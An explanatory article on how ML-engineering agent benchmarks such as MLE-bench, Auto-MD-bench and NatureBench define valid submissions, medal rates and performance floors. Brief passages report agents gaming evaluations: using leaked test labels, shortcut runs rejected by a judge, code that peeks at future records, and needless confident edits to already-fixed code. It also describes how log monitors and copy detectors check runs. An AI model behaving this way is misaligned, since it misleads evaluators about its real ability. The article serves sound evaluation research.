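# Evaluating LLM agents on machine-learning engineering: valid submissions, repeated runs and failed attempts

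## How an agent's run on a machine-learning task becomes a score

Machine-learning engineering is the work of building a model that makes useful predictions from data. It includes cleaning the data, choosing a method, writing and debugging the training code, and testing the model on examples it has not seen. Researchers now test whether a large language model can do this work without human help. A language model only produces text, so evaluators put it inside a scaffold, a program that prompts the model, runs the code it writes, feeds back the output and error messages, and controls what is tried next. The model and its scaffold together are the agent. A run is one independent attempt by one agent at one task. It starts fresh and ends with whatever the agent has submitted when it stops or runs out of time.

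Many of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. In one contest, the Statoil Iceberg Classifier Challenge, competitors had to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. They trained a model on images that came with the right answer, or label, and then applied it to a test set of images whose labels the organisers kept back. Each competitor sent in a file, the submission, with one probability for each test image.

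A formula that the organisers fix beforehand turns that file into a number. For the icebergs it was log loss, which takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the submission gave to the correct answer for each image, then averages the results. A perfect submission scores 0, and one that answers 50% every time scores 0.693. A confident wrong answer adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

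### What the agent receives and what it hands in

OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, released on 10 October 2024, tests agents on 75 Kaggle contests. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 completed contests, dropped those organised by Kaggle's community, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They sorted the final 75 by how long they estimated an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time to train models. The estimate was under two hours for 22 contests (low complexity), two to ten hours for 38 (medium), and more than ten hours for 15 (high). The 22 low-complexity contests also form a smaller version of the benchmark, called Lite, which takes less computing time. One pass through all 75 contests at full length takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor.

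Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret even after a contest closes. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside a tenth of it. The original iceberg test set had about 8,424 images. The benchmark's version has about 320, a fifth of the 1,604 labelled images, and the agent trains on the rest. The agent therefore has fewer labelled examples than the human competitors had and is scored on different images. To check that scores were still comparable, the researchers confirmed that Kaggle's example submissions scored similarly on the old and new test sets.

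The agent gets the contest's description, the data, and 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics card. It must save its predictions as a CSV file (plain text, with values separated by commas) at one exact location on the disk, and a run that leaves no file there has failed. The predictions must come from a model that the agent has trained, so it may not fill in the answers from its own knowledge, and it may not look up other people's solutions. To detect violations, OpenAI supplies one tool that uses a language model to search the logs and another that compares the agent's code with the 50 leading public notebooks for the same contest.

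During the run, the agent can send its submission file to a checking service any number of times. The service confirms that the file is valid or returns an error message, but never gives a score. To find out how good its predictions are, the agent has to hold back some of its training data and test itself on that. After the run, the grader, a program with access to the hidden labels, scores the submission with the contest's formula. In MLE-bench, a valid submission is one that the grader can score.

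### From a raw score to a medal

A log loss of 0.13 on an iceberg task can't sensibly be compared or averaged with an accuracy on another task. MLE-bench therefore converts each score into the place it would have earned among the human competitors. Kaggle runs two leaderboards for a contest, a public one that competitors can see as they work and a private one that decides the result. Chan and colleagues used the private one because they had found that some entries were overfitted to the public one. They then applied Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on how many teams took part.

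| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

The extra 0.2% adds one gold place for every 500 teams. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the resulting cut-offs for several MLE-bench tasks. Gold extends to rank 5 in a contest with 50 teams, rank 10 with 162 teams, and rank 12 with 1,152. The iceberg contest had 3,330 teams, so gold extended to rank 16, which required a log loss of 0.11374 or lower. Bronze in a contest that size extends to roughly rank 333. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper on an agent from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports an average log loss of 0.1349 over three runs on the iceberg task, with a medal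 in each.

Kaggle varies the medal thresholds with the number of teams so that a medal stands for a similar achievement in small and large contests, but the match is only rough. Bronze requires beating 60% of the field when 200 teams enter and 90% when 2,000 do. Leaderboards with many tied or nearly tied scores cause a worse problem. *MLE-World* (2026), a study of how to predict the outcomes of machine-learning experiments, gives the example of a contest to spot cactuses in aerial photographs. In that contest, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so a submission that scores 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the field but doesn't win a medal.

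MLE-bench's main metric, the medal rate, is the percentage of all runs that earn bronze or better. Chan and colleagues meant it to be hard, noting that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. Any threshold discards information, and the choice of threshold can change which agent looks better. In *MLE-World*, which covers 17 tasks with three runs each, an agent using the AIDE scaffold won gold in 11.8% of runs and a variant named Fusion in 5.9%. However, Fusion produced valid submissions more often (96.1% against 78.4%) and placed on average 10.4 percentile points higher among the human competitors. The gold rates amount to six medals against three, which is weak evidence for ranking the agents, and the paper bases its conclusions on the average percentile.

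### The 2024 results, stage by stage

The original results record how far runs got before they dropped out, so they are more informative as a series of stages than as a single medal rate. The best agent of 2024 combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold that the company Weco AI built for Kaggle contests. AIDE has the model write complete solutions, arranges them in a tree, and keeps debugging or improving them until time runs out. The table compares that agent with AIDE using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

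| Share of all runs that | o1-preview (AIDE) | GPT-4o (AIDE) |
|---|---|---|
| made a submission | 98.4% | 70.7% |
| made a valid submission | 82.8% | 54.9% |
| beat the median human competitor | 29.4% | 14.4% |
| won a medal | 16.9% | 8.7% |

Each percentage is a share of all the runs that Chan and colleagues started with that model, which were 16 repetitions of the 75 tasks for o1-preview and 36 for GPT-4o. Subtracting each row from the one above gives the share of runs that ended at each stage. Out of 100 runs with o1-preview, about 2 produced no submission and 16 produced one that the grader could not score. Another 53 got a score but did not beat the median human, and 12 or 13 beat the median without reaching bronze. The remaining 17 earned medals. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures are roughly 29, 16, 40, 6 and 9.

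So the two agents lost almost the same share of runs to unusable files, and much of the difference between them had already arisen one stage earlier, in whether a run left any file. Dividing the medal rate by the valid submission rate makes the point another way. About 20% of o1-preview's valid submissions won a medal, against 16% of GPT-4o's. A lead of nearly two to one over all runs shrinks to about 1.3 to one over valid submissions. (The comparison is a loose one, since the two agents' valid submissions need not fall on the same tasks.)

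Chan and colleagues read the transcripts to see what had gone wrong. Agents did not always use the checking service, although their instructions encouraged it. Some ran commands that overloaded the disk or memory, which killed the process and ended the run early. Agents also rarely considered how long their code would take to run.

An agent's valid submission rate and medal rate depend on its scaffold as well as its model. With the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands, GPT-4o made valid submissions in 52.0% of runs, close to its rate with AIDE, but won medals in only 4.4%. With MLAB, another general-purpose scaffold, it made valid submissions in 44.3% of runs and won medals in 0.8%. Runs with these two scaffolds tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score. The researchers had also adjusted AIDE to treat any solution that produced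 no submission file as a bug.

### Where the benchmark stands now

These stages are still in general use. *MLEvolve* (2026), a paper on a more recent agent, reports a valid submission rate, an above-median rate, a medal rate and the average percentage of human competitors that the agent's submissions beat.

OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard for other teams' results on MLE-bench. The highest medal rate ever entered there is 77.78%, by Disarray, an agent that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in February 2026. The entry is marked for known leakage, meaning that information about the hidden test labels reached the agent, and the maintainers have since moved it to a separate table. In the main table as *ScienceFlow* reproduced it in August 2026, the top entry is Famou-Agent 2.0, with 64.44%.

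That table is out of date. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), a May 2026 request to list the agent Orze, refers to a 24 April note that paused new submissions. The request also shows how much a self-reported score can depend on which tasks are counted. Orze won medals on 20 of 22 tasks in a single run, but the list includes a beginners' contest about a spaceship in place of the official Lite set's taxi-fare task, on which Orze won no medal. On the official 22 tasks, the count would be 19, or 86.4%.

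Newer results for the full benchmark therefore appear in papers. *ScienceFlow* reports medals on 70.22% of tasks, the average of three runs through all 75, which won 54, 53 and 51 medals. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026), from Google and Johns Hopkins University, reports 70.7% in the standard 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours, or 53 and 57 medals, from one run per task at each time limit. The 24-hour result matches ScienceFlow's middle run.

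Results have clearly changed since the stages of 2024. In the 24-hour test, every run of Pro² Agent ended in a valid submission, meaning a file that the grader could score. The agent beat the median human in 84.0% of runs, including about 13% in which it did not win a medal. Complete validity is common near the top of the comparison table that Chen and colleagues compiled, but rates vary further down. R&D-Agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5, made valid submissions on only 53.3% of tasks but won medals on 35.1%. ML-Master, with DeepSeek-R1, made valid submissions on 93.3% and won medals on 29.3%. A high valid submission rate therefore does not guarantee a high medal rate. The systems in the table also differ in hardware and in running time, from 12 to 48 hours, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is not a controlled comparison.

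OpenAI has announced a version 2 of MLE-bench that will fix known faults in about a dozen of the contests and label each leaderboard result with the version used. The papers of August and November 2026 still report on the original 75 contests. However, *ScienceFlow* used a corrected set-up for a speech-recognition task whose test set OpenAI's scripts had prepared wrongly, and left the older agents' figures unchanged, so its comparison on that task mixes two set-ups.

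### Three choices behind a headline figure

Before reporting a medal rate or any other average over runs, evaluators must decide what counts as a valid submission. MLE-bench requires only a file that the grader can score, while other benchmarks also require compliance with the rules or a minimum level of performance.

The evaluator must also choose how many times to run each task. Chan and colleagues ran each task three times by default and up to 36 times for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues ran each task in the full benchmark once.

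In MLE-bench's medal rate, a failed run counts as a run without a medal, just like a valid submission that placed last. If one of a team's three repetitions is missing runs, the leaderboard counts those runs as failures too.

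## Valid if the code runs and the file can be graded

Under the most permissive definition, a submission is valid if the file exists, the code that produced it ran without error, and the file has the format the grader expects, regardless of how good the predictions are. MLE-bench uses this definition. So does *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 18 engineering and scientific tasks, many of them from research competitions. *InnoGym* writes the definition into its formula for a submission's performance, V = C × R, where R is the score on the task's own metric, and C is 1 if the submission passes every check on format and feasibility and 0 otherwise. A validator program computes C, and a separate program computes R only for submissions that pass.

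### What a validator checks

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, spell out their checks in detail. Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 15 medical prediction tasks. For one of them the agent gets records of hospital stays by patients with diabetes and must estimate, for each stay, the probability that the patient is readmitted within 30 days. The file must have exactly two columns, an encounter number and a probability, and one row for each of the 20,419 stays in the test set. The checks for this task come to the following:

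1. The file exists.
2. It opens and can be read as a table.
3. It has the two required columns and no others.
4. Its encounter numbers are those of the test set, with none missing and none added.
5. No encounter number appears twice.
6. Every probability is a finite number between 0 and 1.

Other tasks in the benchmark need slightly different checks on the values. A yes-or-no alarm must be 0 or 1. A survival curve, which gives a patient's estimated chance of still being alive at successive times, must never rise.

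InnoGym's validators treat answer files in much the same way, but they also accept code. For code, the validator checks that the function the task requires is present and that it takes and returns the right kinds of data, then runs it on a small fixed input. It rejects the submission if the function is missing, crashes or returns a result of the wrong type.

There is a strong case for requiring only checks like these. Zhang and colleagues wrote their validators as ordinary procedural code, with no language model or randomness, so the same file always gets the same result. The check takes almost no compute and applies the same rules to every agent. It also needs no hidden labels, because a program can confirm column names and row identifiers without them. Evaluators can therefore give the checker to the agent, as both benchmarks do, and the agent can test its own file without learning how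 good its predictions are. Any stricter rule loses some of these advantages, because a minimum score requires the labels and deciding whether the agent played fair often requires a judge.

Zhou and colleagues ran four agents three times on each task, and 168 of the 180 runs ended in a valid submission. All 12 invalid submissions came from one agent, AI Scientist v2. Five had malformed columns in a survival task, where the agent must report a probability at up to about a hundred time points. Five had the wrong rows in a sepsis task, which requires a separate row for every hour of every patient's stay. One had incorrect patient identifiers, and another had incorrect encounter identifiers. So AI Scientist v2 had produced a readable file in every case. Failures were most frequent where the layout was most laborious. Five of nine sepsis runs failed, compared with two of the 15 runs that required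 a single probability per patient or stay.

The file with incorrect encounter identifiers came from the readmission task, where AI Scientist v2 submitted 20,000 predictions for the 20,419 test stays. The round number may have come from the task description, which puts the test file at "~20k encounters". When Zhou and colleagues repeated the task with two other stated objectives, one of the agent's three runs made the same error under each. These files each covered 98% of the stays but received no credit. Grading a partial file would require someone to decide how to score the missing predictions. A format check avoids that decision, though rejecting these files seems harsh.

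A valid submission rate means little outside its own benchmark because it depends so much on how the files are laid out. The AIDE scaffold produced valid submissions in all 45 of its Auto-MD-bench runs but in only 12 of 30 on InnoGym, based on the success rates that Zhang and colleagues report for ten of their tasks. They link the worst failures to intricate data formats and complex requirements. AIDE also used different language models on the two benchmarks, so the comparison is rough.

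### Why agents fail a check that they can run themselves

Chan and colleagues gave agents a ready-made script for calling MLE-bench's checking service. The service runs the file through the real grader, so a file that passes during the run will also be valid at the end. The design imitates Kaggle, where competitors can often submit up to five times a day and see a public score. MLE-bench withholds the score, which makes it safe to allow unlimited attempts. An agent that saw a score each time could adjust its predictions until they fitted the test labels.

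Even so, the grader rejected many of the files agents submitted. When all three agents used GPT-4o, it rejected about 12% of files from OpenHands, 22% from AIDE and 32% from MLAB. MLAB had the highest rejection rate even though Chan and colleagues had added a validation command to its available actions. This is partly because agents skipped the check, but an agent that does call the validation service must still understand the error message and have time left to fix the file.

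Evaluators can make valid submissions less dependent on the agent by changing the scaffold. Chan and colleagues changed AIDE to consider whether a candidate had produced a valid file, as well as its score, when choosing the final solution. The rule that Zhou and colleagues used for AI Scientist v2 does not check validity. It starts from the latest stage of the search and takes the first selected candidate that has a saved file. AI Scientist v2 saved 41 versions per run on average, so a run could in principle contain a valid file and still count as invalid because the rule picked an invalid one.

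Most crashes don't affect validity. Agents read the error and try again, and the search scaffolds depend on this. Zhou and colleagues modified AIDE and AI Scientist v2 so that a crashed script was recorded as one failed candidate and the search continued. A crash makes the run invalid only if no usable file remains afterwards, for example when the agent exhausts the machine's memory before saving any predictions. The usual protection is to save a simple solution early. One of the four agents, Autoresearch, is the coding agent Codex with an extra page of instructions to build a basic model first and run the format checker before improving anything, because "a valid submission on disk is your safety net". It had its first valid file after 17 minutes on average, against 64 minutes for plain Codex. Both finished with valid submissions in all 45 runs, so the precaution made no difference to the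 final rate in this experiment.

A benchmark that grades only files does not directly test whether the code ran without error. The evaluator infers that it did from the existence of the file, and this inference can be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues reran the code behind one of AI Scientist v2's valid submissions on the same input, it did not reproduce the predictions the agent had submitted.

Code can also run without errors and be wrong. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on an agent for machine-learning research, describes bugs in agents' own evaluation code that produced perfect validation scores whatever the data. The search then favours the candidate with the false score, and the rest of the run is wasted. To prevent this, a separate program now grades each candidate on fixed data whose labels the agent cannot see. On 30 MLE-bench tasks, the agent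 beat an average of 71.8% of human competitors after 24 hours with this grading and 56.8% without it. Bugs account for only part of that difference, because the new grading also removes the luck of testing each candidate on a different split of the data.

### What passes, and what fails through no fault of the agent

The easiest way for an agent to get a valid submission is to hand in a sample file unchanged. Each Auto-MD-bench task includes one in the required format, and the task description labels it valid. For the readmission task, the file gives every stay the same probability, about 11%, which is the overall rate in the training data. Submitting it would count as a valid run, although its predictions do not distinguish one patient from another. MLE-bench's grader would also score one of Kaggle's sample files, but an agent that submitted it would break the rule about training a model.

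This is deliberate. Zhang and colleagues tested their graders with trivial submissions, such as a file that gives every example the same label, and required that each receive a valid but low score. Rejecting such files would mean judging their quality. As a result, some valid submissions are nearly worthless. On InnoGym's task of classifying images of cells, AIDE and CodeAct (the agent that MLE-bench lists as OpenHands) each produced one valid submission in three runs. Both submissions scored about 0.09, while the known human entries on the leaderboard range from 49.15 to 99.76.

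The gap between submission rate and actual success is clearest in software repair, where every attempt is either right or wrong. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran each of four language models five times on each of 50 real bug reports from Python projects. A run counted as submitted if the agent handed in any change to the code, and as resolved if the changed code passed the project's tests.

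| Model | Submitted | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% |

Gemini comes last by submissions and second by bugs fixed. To check whether the rankings could be due to chance, Mehta recomputed them on many random resamples of the results. GPT-5 came first on submissions in 98% of the resamples and Gemini came last in all of them, while Claude always came first on bugs fixed. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a change in all five runs and none of the changes worked. The same happened with Llama 4 on 33 bugs. The failed changes for a given bug were very similar, which suggests that the model had misread the bug report in the same way each time. Mehta calls this silent semantic failure, because checking only whether runs finished would not reveal it.

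In another test, Mehta fixed the bug before giving the agent the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing, but every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. A high submission rate may therefore partly reflect a tendency to submit something whether or not it is warranted.

The size of these gaps does not carry over to machine-learning engineering. Making a non-empty change to code is easier than producing a file that passes six checks, and predictions vary in quality by degree, so nothing corresponds to passing a test unless someone sets a threshold. But the reversal between Gemini and GPT-5 is a good reason not to treat a valid submission rate as a measure of ability, because an agent that submits nothing when it has nothing good to offer will have a lower rate than one that always submits something.

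A format check can also wrongly fail an agent that followed the instructions. OpenAI's list of known faults in MLE-bench includes a task on X-ray images of catheters, whose preparation script leaves columns out of the sample submission. The benchmark's instructions refer agents to the task description or the sample file for the required format, so an agent that copies the sample faithfully may produce a file that the grader can't use. The task is one of 22 in the Lite set, so it accounts for 4.5% of the result. Because the check is deterministic, it rejects such a file every time, and only someone who reads the failed runs will notice the fault.

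### Well-formed submissions that break the rules

A file of predictions does not show how the agent arrived at them. In the sepsis tasks in Auto-MD-bench, an alarm for a given hour may use only the patient's records up to that hour, since a doctor would have no later records. To test for violations, Zhou and colleagues cut off the end of each patient's record, reran the submission's code, and compared the alarms for the remaining hours with the original ones. If the code follows the rule, those alarms stay the same. They flagged a run if more than 0.1% of the alarms changed, either across all the remaining hours or across each patient's last remaining hour.

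They applied the test to the 13 valid sepsis runs by AIDE and AI Scientist v2. Three runs broke the rule, all of them by AIDE, but they stayed valid and kept their scores. Under the format check, AIDE has nine valid sepsis runs out of nine and AI Scientist v2 has four. If validity also required following the rule, AIDE would have six and AI Scientist v2 would still have four.

MLE-bench's two detection tools examine the logs and the code instead of the submission. The log tool uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to check whether the agent wrote the submission without using a trained model, called an outside language model for help, or tried to reach forbidden material. Chan and colleagues ran it on all the medal-winning submissions. It flagged 14.1% of those from o1-preview as written without a trained model, and 11.8% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 for trying to reach forbidden material.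 People then read the flagged runs and found that every flag was a false alarm. If the researchers had disqualified runs based on the tool alone, o1-preview's medal rate would have wrongly fallen from 16.9% to about 14.5%.

The tool that checks for copied code splits each program into small units, ignoring variable names, and measures how many 23-unit sequences two programs share. A submission more than 60% similar to any of the 50 public notebooks is disqualified and reviewed by a person. None of the medal-winning submissions by o1-preview or GPT-4o with AIDE reached that level. The method catches copied text but not a borrowed strategy, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is hard to detect. They upheld no violations of any kind, so they did not have to decide for the 2024 results whether a disqualified run still counts as a valid submission.

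Leaked labels are harder to classify, because the fault lies with the benchmark. OpenAI lists four MLE-bench tasks in which files supplied to every agent reveal something about the hidden answers. In three of them, this is enough for a perfect or nearly perfect score. An agent that reads these files has not accessed anything forbidden, but its score no longer measures engineering. OpenAI ticks the leaderboard's "Known Leakage" column only when a team reports that its agent used leaked labels, so an entry without a tick means only that the team has not reported doing so.

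In April 2026 the top two entries both had ticks: Disarray, with the record medal rate, and LoongFlow, with 62.66%. The best entries without a tick had 61.33%. The leaks on OpenAI's list affect four of the 75 tasks and can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a medal rate, so they cannot fully explain Disarray's lead of more than 16 points over those entries. LoongFlow's lead of 1.3 points could come from a medal in a single leaked task.

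Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) went further in *NatureBench* and withdrew the score from any run that broke the rules. Their 90 tasks come from papers in Nature-family journals, and the agent has four hours to match or beat the published result. Unlike MLE-bench, NatureBench lets agents see their actual test scores as often as they like, so an agent could try to raise its score without solving the problem. To detect such runs, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, examines each run afterwards for shortcuts, such as invented outputs, recovered answers or misuse of the feedback.

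*NatureBench* also reports, for each of its 12 agents, the share of tasks on which the agent obtained any score and the share on which the judge accepted that score. Of the 1,080 runs, 18 never produced output that could be scored, and the judge rejected another 34 for breaking the rules. GPT-5.5 accounts for 13 of those 34, while the two Claude Opus models had no failures of either kind.

### One rate or two

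Valid submission rates on NatureBench depend on whether runs flagged by the judge count as valid. If every run with a score counts, GPT-5.5 reaches 98.9%, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes last with 93.3%. If flagged runs don't count, GPT-5.5 drops to 84.4%, the lowest of the twelve, while GLM-5.1 stays at 93.3%.

Two separate rates give more information than one merged rate. GLM-5.1 lost six runs because it never obtained a score, while GPT-5.5 lost one that way and 13 because the judge rejected them. Those problems need different fixes, and readers could not tell them apart from the merged figures alone. Anyone who prefers a single number can still calculate it from the two. The case for merging is that nobody can use a model whose predictions came from a leaked answer, so calling the run valid is misleading. A separate column is also easy to ignore, and two entries ticked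 in OpenAI's still held the top places. But that is mainly a reason to withdraw the score, which Wang and colleagues did while still publishing both rates.

Evaluators could measure how often the judge is wrong by having people review a random sample of runs from every agent, both flagged and unflagged, without knowing which agent produced each run or what the judge's verdict was. If the judge's verdicts rarely differed from the reviewers', and its errors were spread evenly across agents, a merged rate would be almost as reliable as the format check. If it wrongly flagged one agent more often than another, its bias would look like a difference in competence in the merged rate. The log tool in MLE-bench would have failed this test, because it flagged some agents far more often than others and every flag was wrong.

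Merging compliance into a shared rate is easier to justify when the compliance test is mechanical. The test on the sepsis tasks does not require judging what the agent intended. When Zhou and colleagues reran the three failing programs on complete records, no alarms changed, so random variation in the code did not cause the failures. But even a mechanical test has to cover every agent before its result can be merged. Zhou and colleagues applied theirs to two of their four agents, so a shared rate would have penalized AIDE for failing a test they did not run on Codex or Autoresearch.

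## Valid only if the result reaches a minimum performance

A stricter view requires a submission not only to be gradable but also to reach a performance floor, the lowest score that counts. An unchanged sample file can be graded but is useless to anyone who needs predictions, so calling such a run a success misdescribes what the agent achieved.

The argument for requiring a minimum performance is strong when the agent starts with something that already works. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built from published research, gives the agent a code repository that includes a baseline method. On several tasks, the average run ended well below that baseline, so submitting the baseline unchanged would have scored higher.

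A minimum performance requirement also becomes more informative as format failures disappear. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports valid submissions on 96.89% of MLE-bench tasks, but scores above the median human on only 51.56%. On about 45% of tasks, then, the agent made a valid submission that did not beat the median human. If nearly every leading agent has a valid submission rate close to 100%, the agents differ mainly in how well their submissions score.

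Requiring a minimum score has drawbacks that a format check avoids. The evaluator needs the hidden labels and has to choose a threshold, and two nearly identical scores can fall on opposite sides of it. The choice of threshold matters most, and evaluators have made it in very different ways.

### Floors from guesswork to a published method

MLAgentBench, the benchmark that the MLAB scaffold comes from, uses two of the lowest performance minimums. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes its 15 tasks, most of which include starter code that trains a simple model. A run succeeds if, at its last step, it improves on the starter code's average performance by more than 10%, so an agent that reaches this minimum and then breaks its own solution fails.

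One task is to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. In an example run, the starter model reached an accuracy of 52.53%. To succeed, the agent needed 57.8% if "10%" means a tenth of the starter model's accuracy, or 62.5% if it means ten percentage points. The agent tried a higher learning rate and then dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and both lowered the accuracy. Enlarging the network raised it to 64.31%, which is enough under either reading. If a starter model already had 95% accuracy, no agent could improve it by a tenth, because that would require 104.5%.

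For four of the tasks, the supplied code does not run by itself, so Huang and colleagues compare the agent with random prediction instead. One of these tasks is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing is right half the time. An accuracy just above 55% would meet a minimum of 10% relative improvement, although the task description tells the agent to adapt BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. This minimum rules out little more than an agent that has learned nothing.

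Success rates ranged from almost 90% on a task of classifying papers in a citation network to zero on BabyLM, which requires training a language model on about ten million words. For the 13-task conference version of the benchmark, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) reports an average success rate of 37.5% for the best agent, based on Claude 3 Opus. This average combines quite different achievements, since beating a coin flip by a tenth and beating a trained network by a tenth each count as one success.

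A minimum taken from a person's work is usually more demanding. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 25 tasks built from data-analysis notebooks that people had published on Kaggle. A second language model plays a user who knows what the notebook's author knew, and instructs the agent step by step. A run succeeds if it scores at least as well as the original notebook. Li and colleagues justify this minimum on the grounds that the agent can get the author's choices of features and settings from the simulated user, so it should be able to do about as well.

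However, "about as well" is a looser standard than "at least as well". An agent could follow every instruction and still fail because it started training from different random values and scored slightly below the notebook. Setting the minimum slightly below the human score would allow for such chance differences, but the size of the margin would need to be justified. The notebook is also the work of a single author, so the minimum depends on that author's skill.

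MLE-bench's above-median stage instead bases its minimum on a whole field of competitors, so the minimum depends less on any one person. MLE-bench does not require a submission to reach this stage to be valid.

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 48 tasks from across computer science, sets the strictest minimum. Each task starts from the code released with a research paper, minus the part that implements the paper's contribution. The agent has to write a replacement, and the deleted code is the human reference. A run passes only if its final submission meets the threshold on every metric and every held-out workload (test cases the agent never saw).

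Some thresholds are stricter or looser than the reference's own performance. In a task on generating video faster, the agent's code must take at most 0.96 times as long as the reference, but three measures of image quality need only stay close to the reference's values. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, may fall by up to 0.25 decibels.

Agents can check during the run whether they meet a performance minimum without learning about the hidden answers, which removes one objection to setting a minimum. Whenever the agent submits a patch, a separate judge program scores it on a development set and counts the workloads that meet each threshold. The judge withholds the final test set until the end. This requires a second set of test cases for every task.

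The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 28 of 48 tasks (58%). On 16 of the tasks, every agent failed. Each task also has a combined score from 0 to 100. Most runs that beat the reference on that score still failed because they missed at least one threshold. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's code was faster than the reference on every clip and its output was closer to the ideal on average, but it failed on image quality in two clips.

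Requiring a result to meet every metric's threshold makes sense because a combined score would let an agent offset lower quality with higher speed, which a user who needs both would reject. But the requirement gets harder to meet as the number of thresholds grows. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten thresholds, it would meet all ten only about 60% of the time. Outcomes on similar workloads are probably correlated, which weakens the effect, but tasks with many workloads still demand more consistency than tasks with few.

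### The linear normalised score and its zero point

To compare floors across tasks, evaluators need a common scale. The usual one is the linear normalised score:

s = (m − m0) / (m1 − m0)

Here m is the agent's raw score, m0 is the baseline and m1 is the reference, often a strong human result. A submission that matches the baseline gets 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1. The formula works unchanged for metrics where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign and the changes cancel.

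Suppose a strong reference reaches 95% accuracy on the film reviews. An agent with 80% accuracy scores (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.67 if the baseline is guessing, which is 50% accurate. If the baseline is a simple trained model with 85% accuracy, the same agent scores (0.80 − 0.85) / (0.95 − 0.85) = −0.50.

In the iceberg contest, lower log loss is better. The reference can be the gold cut-off of 0.11374, and the baseline can be the score from predicting 50% every time, which is 0.693. The table adds a second baseline, a hypothetical simple model with a log loss of 0.20.

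| Agent's log loss | s with baseline 0.693 | s with baseline 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1349 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | −0.58 |

A floor at s = 0 therefore accepts the weaker submission under one baseline and rejects it under the other. Changing m0 also changes the gap between agents' scores. The two submissions are 0.20 apart on the first scale and 1.33 apart on the second, because the second scale maps a narrower range of log loss onto the same interval.

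Evaluators choose different zero points, even for the same benchmark. In a side experiment on whether GPT-4o did better on contests it had read about, Chan and colleagues put 0 at the sample submission and 1 at the gold medal score. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) puts 0 at the median human submission for MLE-bench. A submission slightly below the median could get a decent score on the first scale but would get no credit on the second.

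A result can have a high normalised score and still fall below the minimum. *ResearchGym* reports that many of its normalised scores, each the best of three runs, exceed 0.9 but are below the baseline from the starter repository. On those tasks the baseline must score above 0.9, so a score of zero is far below the baseline. Giving m0 and m1 in the task's own units keeps readers from taking 0.9 to mean "nine tenths of the way from the baseline to the best known method".

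### When the human floor misleads

Human scores are easy to interpret as reference points, but on crowded leaderboards they differ very little. In three of the 22 contests in MLE-bench's Lite set, the median score almost equals the top score. Two of these are Kaggle practice contests with tabular data, and the third is about detecting abusive comments.

Suppose that in such a contest the median human classifies 98.0% of the test images correctly and the winner 98.3%. If the agent's test set has 1,000 images, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points from chance alone. An agent exactly as good as the median human would score below the median about half the time and above the winner about a quarter of the time. On a linear scale where the median is 0 and the winner's score is 1, one standard error is 1.5.

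Ranks have the same weakness. Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, a collection of more than 200 Kaggle tasks, score agents by their place among the human entries. If the submission would rank at position p among N, its HumanRank is

s = 1 − p/N

so rank 333 among the 3,330 teams of the iceberg contest gives 0.90. They compute this separately for the public and private leaderboards and take the average. HumanRank always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the original metric, and any improvement that overtakes somebody raises it. On a crowded leaderboard, though, a negligible improvement can overtake hundreds. In the cactus contest, 150 teams rank above the submission that scored 0.99996, but a linear score with its zero at guessing would put it almost level with them.

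Rebuilt test sets are another source of error, because the human scores come from Kaggle's original data. Chan and colleagues compared sample submissions and also checked that gold-level submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. The second check is more useful because sample submissions can miss a change in difficulty. For example, a sample file that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question has a log loss of 0.693 on any test set, easy or hard.

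If the data changes more drastically, results can no longer be compared with the original leaderboard. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks small enough to run in seconds. They generated new tasks with 50 to 200 examples each rather than shrink existing Kaggle datasets, because the old leaderboard scores would no longer apply. They then ran several simple and more complex baseline methods on the same data and used the results as thresholds. These thresholds don't show how an agent compares with human competitors, but the agent and the baselines are at least tested on the same data.

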